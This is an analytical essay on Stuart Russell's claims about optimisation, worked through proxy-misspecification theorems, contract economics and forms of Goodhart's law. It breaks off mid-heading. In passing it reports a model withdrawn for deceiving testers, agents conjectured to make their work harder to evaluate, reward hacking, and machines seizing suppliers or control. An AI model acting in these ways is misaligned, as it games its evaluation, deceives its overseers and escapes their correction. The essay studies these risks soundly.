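# Under what assumptions does better optimisation help or harm people?

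## Two claims about more capable machines

An optimiser is a machine or procedure that searches its available actions for the one that scores best on some objective. Route planners, chess programs and the software that picks which advertisement to show are all optimisers. For most of the history of artificial intelligence (AI), researchers assumed that a better optimiser was a better product. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the field's best-selling textbook, argues that this assumption fails for machines built the usual way but holds for machines built another way.

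In *The Future of AI*, a lecture for a Berkeley course, Russell made two claims about more capable machines. If machines pursue an objective fixed in advance, "Smarter AI => worse outcome". If they do not know what people want and have to learn it from them, "Smarter AI => better outcome". His slides for another talk, *How Not to Destroy the World with Artificial Intelligence*, repeat both claims, with the first referring to social media, his favourite example. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, gave Russell a $25,000 prize for this work. In its announcement, *2025 AI to Benefit Humanity Award Winner* (2025), the society said the key result was that machines of the second kind are "provably beneficial to humans".

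These two slogans need exact terms before anyone can test them. They leave open what the outcome is worse than and in what respect the machine is smarter.

### Intelligent machines and beneficial machines

In *Human Compatible*, his 2019 book for general readers, Russell defines people as intelligent to the extent that we can expect their actions to achieve their objectives. Researchers applied this definition to machines in the 1950s, and Russell thinks the trouble started there. People have their own objectives and every right to pursue them, but a machine has none until somebody supplies them. An intelligent machine, in this sense, is therefore one that achieves whatever objectives it was given. Russell instead calls a machine *beneficial* to the extent that we can expect its actions to achieve *our* objectives.

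A machine can be intelligent without being beneficial if its objectives differ from people's. A machine with a flawless plan for a bad objective is highly intelligent but not at all beneficial. Russell (2022) notes in *If We Succeed* that researchers have worked on systems that are better at making decisions, which is not the same as making better decisions.

Russell uses the term **standard model** for the usual approach, in which people specify an objective and the machine optimises it. The term covers far more than AI. Control engineers minimise a cost function, which typically measures how far a system strays from the desired behaviour; statisticians minimise expected loss; economists design policies to maximise welfare or profit. The objective doesn't have to be represented inside the machine. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe*,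 Russell observed that two popular kinds of reinforcement learning (training a program by rewarding it) produce agents that hold no representation of their objective. The reward shapes how such an agent acts after training, but the agent has no way to assess whether its objective is wrong.

Russell argues that things go wrong because nobody can write down what people want completely and correctly. He calls this the King Midas problem. Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold, and this included his food, his drink and his family. Russell returned to the myth in an October 2026 interview, The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*. OpenAI had just scrapped a model it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra, because tests had shown it to be deceptive. A Ukrainian summary of the interview, InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо*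 (2026), includes a detail that retellings often miss, which is that Midas expressed his wish as clearly as anyone could. Wording the same wish more carefully would not have helped him. Russell concluded in the interview that a machine that knows exactly what we want is an unattainable goal.

Turing and the mathematician Norbert Wiener raised this worry before Russell. Turing (1951), in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a BBC radio programme, predicted that thinking machines would soon outstrip us and that "we should have to expect the machines to take control". Russell believes Turing had misaligned fixed objectives in mind, though Turing gives no mechanism in that sentence. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, described one. He imagined a machine that learns to fight wars from a war game. If the rules for winning the game differ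 from what the country really wants, the machine may win on points and sacrifice the nation's survival to do it. He also imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner is bankrupted by a huge stock of unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener thought that the more efficient machines became, the nearer their dominance over people would come, partly because a fast machine may finish its task long before its owners understand what it is doing.

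### The machine that does not know what people want

Russell's replacement for the standard model rests on three principles, which he addresses to the people who design machines:

1. The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as fully as it can.
2. The machine starts out uncertain about what those preferences are.
3. Human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them.

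Russell defines "preferences" broadly, as preferences among lotteries over complete futures, meaning gambles on every way the world could go. If people would rather not grow feeble and dependent, that preference counts too, and Russell's example is a machine that declines to tie your shoelaces for you. He regards the machine's uncertainty about these preferences more as a plain fact about any machine's situation than as a principle, but safety depends on it, because a machine that is certain of its objective has no reason to listen when someone shouts "stop". Russell also defines behaviour broadly, to include commands, requests, inaction, the things people build and the institutions they live under.

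The mathematical form of this is an **assistance game**, in which a human and a machine share one payoff, the human's utility, but only the human initially knows what it is. The machine learns about it from the human's actions, and the human, knowing this, may act in ways that teach the machine. In the solutions Russell describes, the machine asks questions, seeks permission and, by a theorem that holds under stated assumptions, lets people switch it off. Russell (2024), in *AI*, a talk to safety researchers, said he had spent a decade looking for a mathematical problem whose solution would please us "no matter how well" the machine solves it. That goal restates the hopeful slogan more carefully.

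Some existing machines fit neither approach. In the same talk Russell said that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, do not optimise a fixed objective. Their developers train them to imitate human writing, and because human writers have goals, a good imitator will probably acquire goals of its own. For example, a chatbot that tries to persuade its user to marry it has picked up a goal that is normal for a human but absurd for a machine. Russell regards this as worse than the standard model. Evidence about language models bears only indirectly on his claim about fixed objectives, at least where imitation rather than reward shaped the behaviour.

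### Utility, expectation and belief

**Utility** is a number that expresses how good an outcome is for somebody, by that person's own preferences. The idea goes back to the eighteenth-century mathematician Daniel Bernoulli, who replaced external measures of value, usually money, with an internal one. **True utility** here means the utility of the people a machine's actions affect. For now, we assume there is only one such person, because combining several people's utilities raises its own problems. A **proxy** is an objective that stands in for true utility and differs from it somewhere, as exam marks stand in for learning.

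Actions rarely have certain results, so we judge them by their **expected utility**, the average utility of their possible outcomes, weighted by probability. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences meet certain consistency conditions acts as though maximising expected utility. One of those conditions is that a person who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.

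Probabilities can describe a machine's ignorance of people as well as its ignorance of the world. Take a program that books flights for a traveller and does not know whether she cares more about price or about speed. The figures that follow are invented. The program begins with a **prior**, the probabilities it assigns before seeing any evidence: 70% that she cares about price, 30% that she cares about speed. Then it observes her paying for a taxi when there was a bus. Suppose people who care about speed do this 80% of the time, and people who care about price 20% of the time. Bayes' rule gives the **posterior**, the probability after the evidence, that she cares about speed:

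(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.24 / 0.38 ≈ 0.63

The taxi ride changes which flight the program should book, from the cheap one to the fast one. Suppose a cheap, slow flight has a utility of 10 for a traveller who cares about price and 2 for one who cares about speed, and a fast, expensive flight has utilities of 4 and 9. Under the prior, the cheap flight has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6, and the fast one has 5.5. Under the posterior, the cheap flight falls to about 4.9 and the fast one rises to about 7.2.

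The example also shows why uncertainty is useless by itself. If the program could never observe the traveller, it would behave exactly like a program with a fixed objective that scores the cheap flight 7.6 and the fast one 5.5. Russell concedes that uncertainty that nothing can resolve averages out and leaves an ordinary optimisation problem. An assistance game differs from the standard model because the machine keeps receiving information about preferences while it works.

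### Claims about a slope

Let c be a machine's capability, meaning how far it can raise the score of whatever objective it pursues. Let V(c) be the expected true utility of running a machine of capability c, with V(0) the value of having no machine. Russell's two slogans then say that V falls as c rises if the machine has a fixed objective, and that V rises with c, or at least never falls, in an assistance game.

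The fixed-objective claim has a strong version, in which V falls from the start, and a weak one, in which V falls only beyond some level of capability. The strong version is hard to believe, and Russell does not seem to hold it. In the October 2026 interview, as InternetUA reports it, he said that the standard model worked well in laboratories. A robot that can only move around a building will carry out an order such as "go to the lift" without incident, because the person giving the order can foresee nearly everything the robot might do. Problems begin when the machine can do much more. We should therefore expect V to rise at first and then fall, and to fall only if the objective differs from true utility. Russell treats the standard model as a special case of his own, for situations where people can state their objective completely and correctly, and he does not object to it there.

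For assistance games, "provably beneficial" and "the smarter the better" are different claims that need separate proofs. Russell reports that, under certain assumptions about the machine's prior, a machine that solves an assistance game has "nonnegative value to humans", or V(c) ≥ V(0) in the present notation. This inequality sets a minimum for V(c) but doesn't imply that V rises with c. If V(0) = 2, V(1) = 8 and V(2) = 5, the machine is beneficial at both levels of capability, but the more capable version is worse.

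The notation V(c) treats capability as a single number, but Russell himself rejects the idea that intelligence has a single scale. For example, a search engine has an excellent memory but cannot plan at all, while a chess program plans very well but has no memory. The notation makes sense only when c measures one kind of improvement and everything else stays the same.

### Four things "harm" can mean

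"Worse outcome" is ambiguous in a way that matters. Here is an invented curve for a machine with a fixed objective:

| Capability c | 0 (no machine) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V(c) | 2 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |

Going from capability 2 to capability 3 does harm in the mildest sense, which we can call *overshoot*: people would have done better with somewhat less optimisation. The machine is still worth having, because people get 4 with it and 2 without it. At capability 4 they get 1, so the machine does *net harm*, meaning that they would be better off without it. Wiener's bottle factory goes through both stages. It overshoots when it produces past the right stopping point, and by the time of the bankruptcy the owner would presumably wish he had never automated.

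*Unbounded harm* means that for any number, however low, some level of capability brings V below it. The table does not show whether this happens. After capability 4, V might keep falling without bound, or it might stay at 1, in which case the net harm is real but limited.

*Catastrophe* is harm from which people cannot recover. AAAI describes the danger Russell works on as an "irreversible situation" in which humanity's interests no longer hold sway. Catastrophe is logically separate from unbounded harm. If utility has a minimum possible value and human extinction has that value, then harm is bounded, but extinction is still a catastrophe.

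Because V is an average, it can be high even when a catastrophe is possible. A machine that yields 10 with probability 99% and −100 with probability 1% has an expected value of 9.9 − 1 = 8.9, far better than the 2 that people get without it. Anyone who thinks −100 stands for the end of civilisation may reasonably want to know more than the average. Conversely, even solid evidence that a system overshoots does not establish that it does net harm, let alone that it ends in disaster.

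### Search, options and knowledge

A machine can become more capable in at least three ways. It can search more of the options it already has. It can gain new options, as when a program gets access to the internet or a bank account. Or it can learn more about the world and so predict more accurately what each option will lead to. Speed, which troubled Wiener, partly belongs to the first way, because a faster machine examines more options in the same time. Speed also leaves people less time to step in.

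New options make the clearest case. Suppose a machine chooses among plans, each with a proxy score and a true value, and suppose the numbers are these:

| Plan | Proxy score | True value |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 |
| B | 5 | 4 |
| C | 6 | 1 |

At first only plans A and B are available. A machine that maximises the proxy picks B, and people get 4. The proxy is slightly inaccurate, but this does no harm because it ranks the two plans correctly. Then the machine becomes able to carry out plan C. It picks C, which has the highest proxy score, and people get 1. A machine that maximises true utility picks B in both cases, so people still get 4.

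Whatever numbers we choose, the true-utility machine cannot do worse when it has more options. Let S be the old set of options and T a larger set that contains all of S. The best plan in S is also in T, so the best plan in T is at least as good. This argument holds only if the machine finds the best plan and the new options don't change the value of the old ones. The second condition can fail when you acquire a weapon, because a rival who learns of it may make your peaceful plans worth less.

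The same guarantee applies to the proxy machine, but it covers only the proxy score. That score rose from 5 to 6, as guaranteed, while the people the machine works for lost three quarters of what they had.

The other kinds of capability can produce the same fall with the same three plans. Suppose all three are available from the start, but the machine stops searching after two and chooses B. If it searches longer, it finds C and chooses that instead. Or suppose it examines all three but underestimates C's proxy score as 4, so it again chooses B. With a better understanding of the world, it corrects the estimate to 6 and chooses C.

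A machine clever enough to find plan C may also notice that C is bad for people. With a fixed objective, this makes no difference, because the machine ranks plans by proxy score, not by true value. In his Berkeley lecture, Russell dismisses the argument that machines will automatically become benevolent as they become more intelligent. His dismissal follows from his definitions, since we can't infer which score a machine is raising from how skilled it is at raising it. Knowledge of people's preferences can improve the outcome only if the objective uses that knowledge, as it does in an assistance game.

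Giving the proxy machine more options guarantees neither improvement nor decline for people. If plan C's true value were 5 instead of 1, the machine would still pick C, and people would go from 4 to 5. To conclude "smarter AI, worse outcome", Russell needs the further premise that among the plans a more capable machine can reach, those with the highest proxy scores tend to be bad for people.

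## Objectives that leave out something people value

High-scoring plans may be bad for people because the objective leaves out something they care about. In *Of myths and moonshine*, a piece for Edge.org, Russell (2014) wrote that if an objective depends on only some of the variables a system controls, the system "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", and people may care a great deal about one of them. The word "often" leaves it unclear when to expect this problem.

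In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) worked out conditions under which optimising an incomplete proxy is counterproductive. They proved that in some worlds, a machine that pursues any incomplete proxy far enough will make people worse off than they were at the start, with no limit to how much worse.

### Four attributes and one budget

In this model, the state of the world is a list of L numbers called attributes, each standing for something a person values. Raising any attribute increases true utility but also uses more of a limited resource, such as money, time or space. Only states within the budget are possible, and giving up some of one attribute frees resources for any other. Each attribute also has a minimum value.

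People give the machine a proxy, which is its only connection to what they want. The proxy depends on only J of the L attributes, where J is less than L, and rises with each of those J. The machine changes the world step by step, staying within the budget, until the proxy is as high as it can go.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a recommender system, the software that decides which posts or videos to show. Its designer cares about advertising revenue (A), the quality of engagement (B), the diversity of the content (C) and the well-being of the community (D). True utility is A + B + C + D, but the designer puts only A and B in the proxy because revenue is easy to measure and community well-being is extremely hard to measure. The budget, which represents the limits on users' attention and screen space, caps A² + B² + C² + D² at 100.

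The starting point and path below are invented. The system starts with little revenue (A) or engagement (B) but plenty of diversity (C) and well-being (D), and none of the four can fall below zero. The machine raises A and B by equal amounts, and lowers C and D by equal amounts to do so.

| State (A, B, C, D) | Proxy (A + B) | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 7, 7) | 2 | 16 |
| (3, 3, 6.4, 6.4) | 6 | 18.8 |
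| (5, 5, 5, 5) | 10 | 20 |
| (6, 6, 3.7, 3.7) | 12 | 19.5 |
| (7, 7, 1, 1) | 14 | 16 |
| (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0) | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy rises at every step. People also gain until the state reaches (5, 5, 5, 5). After that, further optimisation reduces their gains, and past (7, 7, 1, 1) they are worse off than when the machine started.

Utility starts to fall because the budget counts the square of each attribute, so each increase uses more of the budget than the last. Raising A from 1 to 2 uses 3 units, but raising it from 7 to 8 would use 15. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the *sensitivity* of an attribute as, roughly, the utility people gain per unit of budget spent on it. At the start, A has a sensitivity of 0.5 and C only 0.07, so moving resources from C to A raises utility a lot. At (5, 5, 5, 5) all four sensitivities are equal, and every trade after that lowers utility. To raise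 the proxy by the final 0.14, the machine uses up all the remaining diversity and well-being, which lowers people's utility by 1.86.

If the designers had put C and D in the proxy instead, people would have lost from the first step, because those attributes were already plentiful. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell tried every pair of attributes as the proxy in their version of the example, and each ended in a loss.

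### Down to the floor

Their Theorem 1 shows that if the machine's changes settle down to some state, every attribute that the proxy omits is at its floor in that state. To see why, suppose an omitted attribute were still above its floor. The machine could lower it a little without reducing the proxy score, and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the proxy includes. This would raise the proxy score, so the machine's changes would not yet have settled.

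This result does not by itself show that anyone is worse off. Suppose there are only two attributes, A and B, each with a floor of zero, and their sum can be at most 10. True utility is 2A + B. If A and B both start at 5, utility is 15. A machine that maximises A ends with A at 10 and B at 0. B is at its floor, as the theorem implies, but utility has risen to 20, the maximum possible. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that the final state "may not even be suboptimal".

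If the floors are removed, either attribute can fall indefinitely. A machine that maximises A can then move on to (20, −10), which is worth 30 to people, and to (110, −100), which is worth 120. More optimisation helps them without limit, even though the objective ignores one of the two attributes they value. If the machine maximises B instead, it moves to (−10, 20), which is worth 0 to people, and then to (−100, 110), which is worth −90.

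The two proxies are equally incomplete, but a unit of A is always worth two units of B, however much A and however little B people already have. A trade that helps once therefore helps every time it is repeated. People's preferences rarely work this way. The thousandth hour of entertainment is worth less than the first, and an hour of sleep is worth more when you are short of it. In a modified example, each attribute is worth 1 per unit above zero and 3 per unit below zero. B could be money, if going into debt hurts more than the same sum in savings helps. True utility is 10 at (5, 5), but a machine that maximises A lowers it to −10 at (20, −10) and −190 at (110, −100). Maximising B now does the same damage, so neither incomplete objective is safe.

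### When every incomplete objective ends in harm

The general condition, given in Theorem 2, is that for every level of utility u, the set of states that are within the budget and worth at least u to people is *compact*. In this setting, compactness means that the set is bounded in every direction, so changing the world too much in any direction makes it either over budget or worth less than u. The debt example meets the condition. The example with utility 2A + B fails it, because the states (20, −10), (110, −100) and so on continue without limit while utility keeps rising.

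If the condition holds, optimising any incomplete proxy eventually brings true utility to u or below, however low u is, provided that some omitted attribute has a low enough floor. If the condition fails, at least one incomplete proxy does not have this effect, but others can still cause harm, as the machine that maximises B in the 2A + B example shows.

The table shows how the proof works. People started with a value of 16. Among all possible states worth at least that much to them, the highest proxy score is 14, at (7, 7, 1, 1). From there the machine can still raise its score by lowering C and D slightly and using the freed resources to increase A and B. Every state with a score above 14 is worth less than 16 to people, so a machine that keeps raising its score must eventually leave them worse off than they started. The proof assumes only that the machine eventually gets as close as possible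 to the highest score, whatever its search method or path.

Compactness is hard to check directly, so Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also offer a set of conditions that together guarantee it (Proposition 1):

- The sensitivity of each attribute never rises as people get more of it, and eventually shrinks towards zero.
- Utility and resource use are both *additively separable*, meaning that each is a sum of separate terms, one per attribute, so that the value or cost of one attribute doesn't depend on the level of another.
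- An extra unit of any attribute always uses at least some minimum amount of the resource.

These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. In the debt example, sensitivity falls from 3 to 1 and no further, yet harm is still unlimited.

One referee for NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that reviewed the paper, was unimpressed by Theorem 2, paraphrasing it as saying that moving arbitrarily far must lower utility arbitrarily unless one can move arbitrarily far without lowering it so much. The referee also thought that the assumption that everything rises with every attribute was "doing a lot of work", and that additive separability was an incredibly strong assumption. These criticisms seem fair. The proofs are easy once we accept the premises, so whether the theorem applies to a real machine depends almost entirely on whether the premises hold for it.

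### Where the premises can fail

*Attributes may be produced jointly.* The model assumes that reducing diversity always frees resources for revenue. But reducing diversity can also reduce revenue, because bored users leave. Suppose diversity must be at least half of revenue, and well-being at least half of engagement quality. The highest possible proxy score is then about 12.6, at (6.3, 6.3, 3.2, 3.2), a state worth 19 to people. The machine still overshoots the best state, which is worth 20, but it no longer does net harm. If only diversity and revenue are linked, the machine reduces well-being to zero as before, and people end up with 16.4, barely more than they started with.

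Theorem 1 therefore needs a stricter reading of "omitted". An attribute missing from the proxy may still be protected by one that the proxy includes. The attributes at risk are those that people value but that the machine does not need in order to optimise the proxy.

*A high floor limits the harm.* If a law kept diversity and well-being at 2 or more, the machine would stop at about (6.8, 6.8, 2, 2). People would have a utility of 17.6, still more than the 16 they began with. In this example, net harm requires a floor below 1. Even without floors, utility would fall no further than 14.1, because the square of a negative number is positive, so pushing diversity below zero would use up budget instead of freeing it. Unlimited harm requires an attribute that can keep falling and, as it falls, keep releasing something the machine can use. Debt and pollution may behave this way over a wide range,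 though hardly forever.

The theorem guarantees that harm eventually occurs in the limit of optimising power, but it doesn't show when. In the recommender example, people drop below their starting point only after the machine reaches 99% of the highest possible score. At 95% they still have about 17.9. These percentages depend on the squared budget and would be quite different with another one, but the theorem is consistent with a long stretch in which better optimisation helps everybody. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) derives conditions for a catastrophic outcome under several kinds of imperfect proxy, also in the limit of optimising power.

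Researchers disagree about whether real machines come close to this limit. Rohin Shah, who writes the Alignment Newsletter, called the paper "a nice formalization" of several important points. But in the same issue he said he did not much like the picture in which AI risk comes from machines that maximise the wrong reward, and in the comments he doubted that maximising expected utility was a good model of what AI systems will be like by default. He thought this was probably a minority view. A NeurIPS referee similarly objected that the model assumes a machine that can carry out any task, whereas engineers build systems for one limited task and test the objective before they rely on it. This objection fits Russell's robot in the building, which has too few options to reach the bad states, better than it fits a general-purpose agent.

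*More of an attribute may not always raise the proxy.* Theorem 1 needs a proxy that always rises with the attributes in it. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, considers a machine built to make exactly 15 widgets. Conventional methods yield 10 and efficient ones 15, while taking over the world would yield an astronomical number. A machine that maximises widgets does best by taking over the world, but one that aims for exactly 15 seems to gain nothing by going beyond efficient production.

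The post argues that this safety is fragile. Suppose the machine loses points according to the square of its distance from 15. In an uncertain world, its expected loss is the variance of its output plus the square of the distance between average output and 15. If efficient production averages 15 with a standard deviation of 3, the machine loses 9 points on average. By hoarding spare capacity and taking control of its suppliers, it might cut the standard deviation to 0.1 and the loss to 0.01. So even with a moderate target, the machine aims for an extremely low variance. How far it would go depends on the other penalties for reducing the variance, and the scoring rule includes none.

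### Paying for one task among several

Economists met the same problem in employment contracts, where the optimiser is a person. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) considered a worker with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. Their main example is paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would neglect curiosity and creative thinking to drill the basic skills that the tests cover. Holmstrom and Milgrom proved that this can happen, and that a fixed salary can be better than any bonus.

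"Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses" gives the example of a contractor who renovates a house. The owner can measure whether he finishes on time, but not his courtesy or attention to detail. The contractor doesn't mind working up to a point, and beyond that he dislikes extra work equally, whatever the task. Under a fixed wage, he is willing to divide his effort as the owner asks. With even a small bonus for punctuality, he puts all his effort into finishing on time. If a job done without care is worthless, the best bonus is zero, even if punctuality is easy to measure and the contractor doesn't mind risk.

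This result depends on the two tasks competing for the same effort. In the general model, the best bonus depends on how doing one task affects the cost of the other. Suppose that each unit of basic or creative teaching is worth 1 to a school, and that tests measure basic teaching perfectly but nothing measures creative teaching. Suppose also that each unit of either activity raises the teacher's cost for the next unit of the same activity by 1. If neither activity affects the cost of the other, the best bonus is 1 per unit of basic teaching. If each unit of one raises the cost of the next unit of the other by 0.5, the best bonus falls to 0.5. If it lowers that cost by 0.5, perhaps because pupils who read well are easier to interest in ideas, the best bonus rises to 1.5. This last case is the economists' version of joint production, in which the tasks help each other and a strong incentive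 on the measured one is beneficial.

Evidence from British medicine suggests that the harm can be real but small. Under the Quality and Outcomes Framework, family doctors in the UK earn extra pay for meeting certain measured standards. A systematic review, *Effect of UK Quality and Outcomes Framework pay-for-performance programme*, found no strong evidence that the scheme affected unrewarded care after one year, but some evidence of small declines relative to earlier trends by the third year. The direction fits the multitask theory, but doctors did not reduce unrewarded care to the minimum.

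Doctors care about patients whether or not anyone pays them to. Holmstrom and Milgrom likewise had to assume that teachers would teach some higher-order skills without a bonus, because otherwise a fixed salary would have achieved nothing. A machine of the kind Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe has no such motive, so it would not do decent work if its proxy objective were taken away.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) centre their comparison on this difference in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*. Real contracts almost never cover every contingency, because nobody can foresee them all, drafting is expensive, and courts cannot verify some of the facts that matter. Designers leave gaps in reward functions for much the same reasons, so Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield regard misspecified rewards as routine rather than accidental. Suppose a worker is paid for every box she carries across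 a room, and one day there is a vase in her path. Her contract doesn't cover vases, but she walks around it because she knows that she might have to pay for the damage, lose her job or feel ashamed. Law and custom fill the gap in her contract with implied terms. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes knocks the vase over, because nothing fills the gap in its reward function.

Even people exploit gaps in a contract when its implied terms are weak. Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Proper Scope of Government*, studied private firms that run prisons under government contracts. The contractor can cut costs in ways that lower quality without breaching the contract, such as by hiring cheaper guards. He ignores the loss of quality and keeps cutting until further savings aren't worth his effort, so he cuts too much. But contracting out is still better than public provision when cost cutting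 does little damage to quality, and competition can remove the problem if customers can judge quality and go elsewhere. Hart and colleagues also assume that a cut never destroys more value than it saves, which rules out the worst cases.

In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) apply the multitask model to AI. Their agent divides limited effort among several qualities of its work, and the evaluation that shapes its behaviour covers only some of them. They prove that, whatever the training method, the agent puts too little effort into the qualities that aren't evaluated. If effort on one quality also improves another, the distortion shrinks, but it disappears only if the link is perfect.

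A small calculation shows how this differs from the theorem of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell. Suppose two qualities are equally valuable, each is equal to the square root of the effort spent on it, and the agent has 100 units of effort. The best split is 50–50, which gives a total value of 14.1. If evaluation covers only the first quality and drives half of the agent's behaviour, while the other half follows people's true priorities, the split is 80–20 and the total is 13.4. With four times as much effort, the total doubles to 26.8. Even if evaluation drove all of the agent's behaviour, the same increase in effort would raise the total from 10 to 20. In this example, people get less than they could have had, but a more capable agent never makes them worse off.

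The two models give different results because they differ in whether the machine can reduce the qualities that nobody measures. In Wang and Huang's model, these qualities start at zero and cannot go lower, so the agent can only neglect them. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, diversity and well-being exist before the machine is introduced, and it can turn them into revenue. Anyone who argues that a more capable machine with an incomplete objective will make people worse off has to show that it can take away something they already have.

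Wang and Huang offer two reasons to expect trouble as agents gain more tools. The first is that tools interact, so the number of things that can go wrong grows roughly with the number of pairs of tools, while the effort available for evaluation usually grows more slowly. If one pair in ten interacts and evaluators can check one quality per tool, they cover at most 69% of the qualities with 10 tools and 17% with 100. These percentages count all qualities equally, though many of the unchecked ones may hardly matter. Wang and Huang also claim that an evaluator that gives a single overall score covers only one quality. This goes too far, because a single score can depend on many qualities. True utility is also a single number, and a machine that maximised it would neglect nothing.

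Their second reason is a conjecture, which they support with a partial analysis but have not proved. They suggest that beyond some level of capability, an agent gains more by making its work harder to evaluate than by doing it better, and that people's welfare may fall as the agent improves past that point.

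## Objectives that measure the right thing with error

While an incomplete objective leaves out something people value, other objectives measure the right thing inaccurately. An employer interviews applicants to find out how well they would do the job, but some people interview better than they work. Companies that train chatbots have the same problem with a *reward model*, a program that scores a chatbot's answers after being trained on people's judgements of earlier ones.

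Let G be an option's true utility, M its measured score and e the error, so that M = G + e. A more capable machine examines more options and picks the one with the highest M. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern worded Goodhart's law as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." How much worse M becomes as a measure of G depends on how often very large errors occur, and on whether bad options have them more often than good ones.

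### When selection helps but disappoints

In the simplest case, G and e both follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with an average of zero. They are also *independent*, meaning that an option's true utility gives no clue to its error. If they have the same variance too, nothing distinguishes them statistically, so once we know their sum M, we should expect the same contribution from each. The expected value of G is therefore M/2. In general it is

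M × var(G) / (var(G) + var(e)),

which is a fixed fraction of the score. With both variances equal to 1, the averages are:

| Options examined | Score of the winner | True utility of the winner | Highest true utility available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |

More search keeps finding better options, but the winner is worth only half its score, so the gap between score and worth keeps growing. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, call this *regressional* Goodhart and point out that no inexact measure can avoid it. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems in the theory of rational agents, describes it as the easiest kind to beat: "just use Bayes". Here that means halving every score, which doesn't change which option the machine picks but keeps people from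 expecting too much of it.

The correlation between M and G is 0.71 across all options but only about 0.30 among the top 1% of scores, because the top scores are so close together that the differences between them are weak evidence about G. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) proved in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the correlation goes to zero as selection gets stricter, though extremely slowly. Choosing the highest score is still the best policy, even though someone who looked only at the top options might conclude that the measure had stopped working.

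Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, dropped the assumption that G and the error are independent. If G has variance a, the error has variance b and their covariance is c, the expected value of G at high scores is (a + c)/(a + b + 2c) times the score. They assume that a is larger than b, which keeps this fraction positive. Without that assumption it can be negative. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, it is −1/4, so the expected value of G falls without limit as the machine selects harder. But a + c is also the covariance between G and M, so in this case higher scores go with lower G among ordinary options too, and a modest test would show this. With normal distributions, therefore, a measure that works on ordinary options keeps working on extreme ones.

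### Thin and heavy tails

Other distributions lack this property. A distribution has a *heavy tail* if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve as x grows. Wealth has a heavy tail, with some people many thousands of times richer than average, while height has a thin tail, with nobody three times as tall as average.

An example with two options, whose true utilities are 1 and 0, shows why tails matter. An option passes if its score, which is its true utility plus an error, reaches a cut-off t. The better option therefore needs an error of at least t − 1, and the worse one needs at least t. The table shows how many times more likely the better option is to pass for three kinds of error: normal with a standard deviation of 1, exponential with an average of 1, and a *power law* in which the error exceeds x with probability 1/x³.

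| Cut-off | Normal error | Exponential error | Power-law error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 2.7 | 8 |
| 5 | 110 | 2.7 | 2.0 |
| 20 | 310 million | 2.7 | 1.2 |

If the error is normally distributed, raising the cut-off increasingly favours the better option, because large errors are so rare that an option needing a slightly smaller one is much more likely to pass. If the error follows a power law, this advantage fades as the cut-off rises. Nearly all the options that pass a very high cut-off do so because of a very large error, and an option that is one unit better is hardly more likely to pass.

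Suppose true utility is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the error in measuring it is always at least 0.1 and exceeds any larger x with probability (0.1/x)³. The measure looks excellent because its correlation with true utility is 0.96.

| Options that pass | Cut-off | Average true utility |
|---|---|---|
| All | none | 0.50 |
| Top 8% | 1.07 | 0.92 |
| 1 in 2,700 | 2 | 0.67 |
| 1 in 89,000 | 5 | 0.56 |
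| 1 in 7.4 million | 20 | 0.51 |

Stricter selection raises average true utility a great deal at first, but lowers it beyond roughly the top 8%. El-Mhamdi and Hoang found the same rise and fall in their power-law case, and showed that the correlation between M and G turns negative among the top scores. As a rough limit on selection, they suggest keeping about the top 49% when the overall correlation is 0.9 and about the top 14% when it is 0.99. This rule is crude, because following it in the example above would mean stopping at the top 30%, where average true utility is only 0.84.

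El-Mhamdi and Hoang found that true utility rises and then levels off when the error is exponential. Heavy tails can also help people. If true utility follows a power law with a heavier tail than the error, M becomes an almost perfect guide among the highest scores, because a very high score is then much more likely to come from high true utility than from a large error.

Researchers label these outcomes inconsistently:

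| Form of Goodhart's law | El-Mhamdi and Hoang | Majka and El-Mhamdi |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | (no such category) | The correlation among top scores goes to zero, but true utility still approaches its maximum |
| Weak | The correlation among top scores is near zero, and more selection is useless | True utility stays below some level short of its maximum |
| Strong | The correlation among top scores is negative, and more selection is harmful | True utility goes to its minimum |

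The power-law example is strong by the first definition but weak by the second, because people end up worse off than at the peak but no worse off than with no selection.

### Why independent error cannot push people below the average

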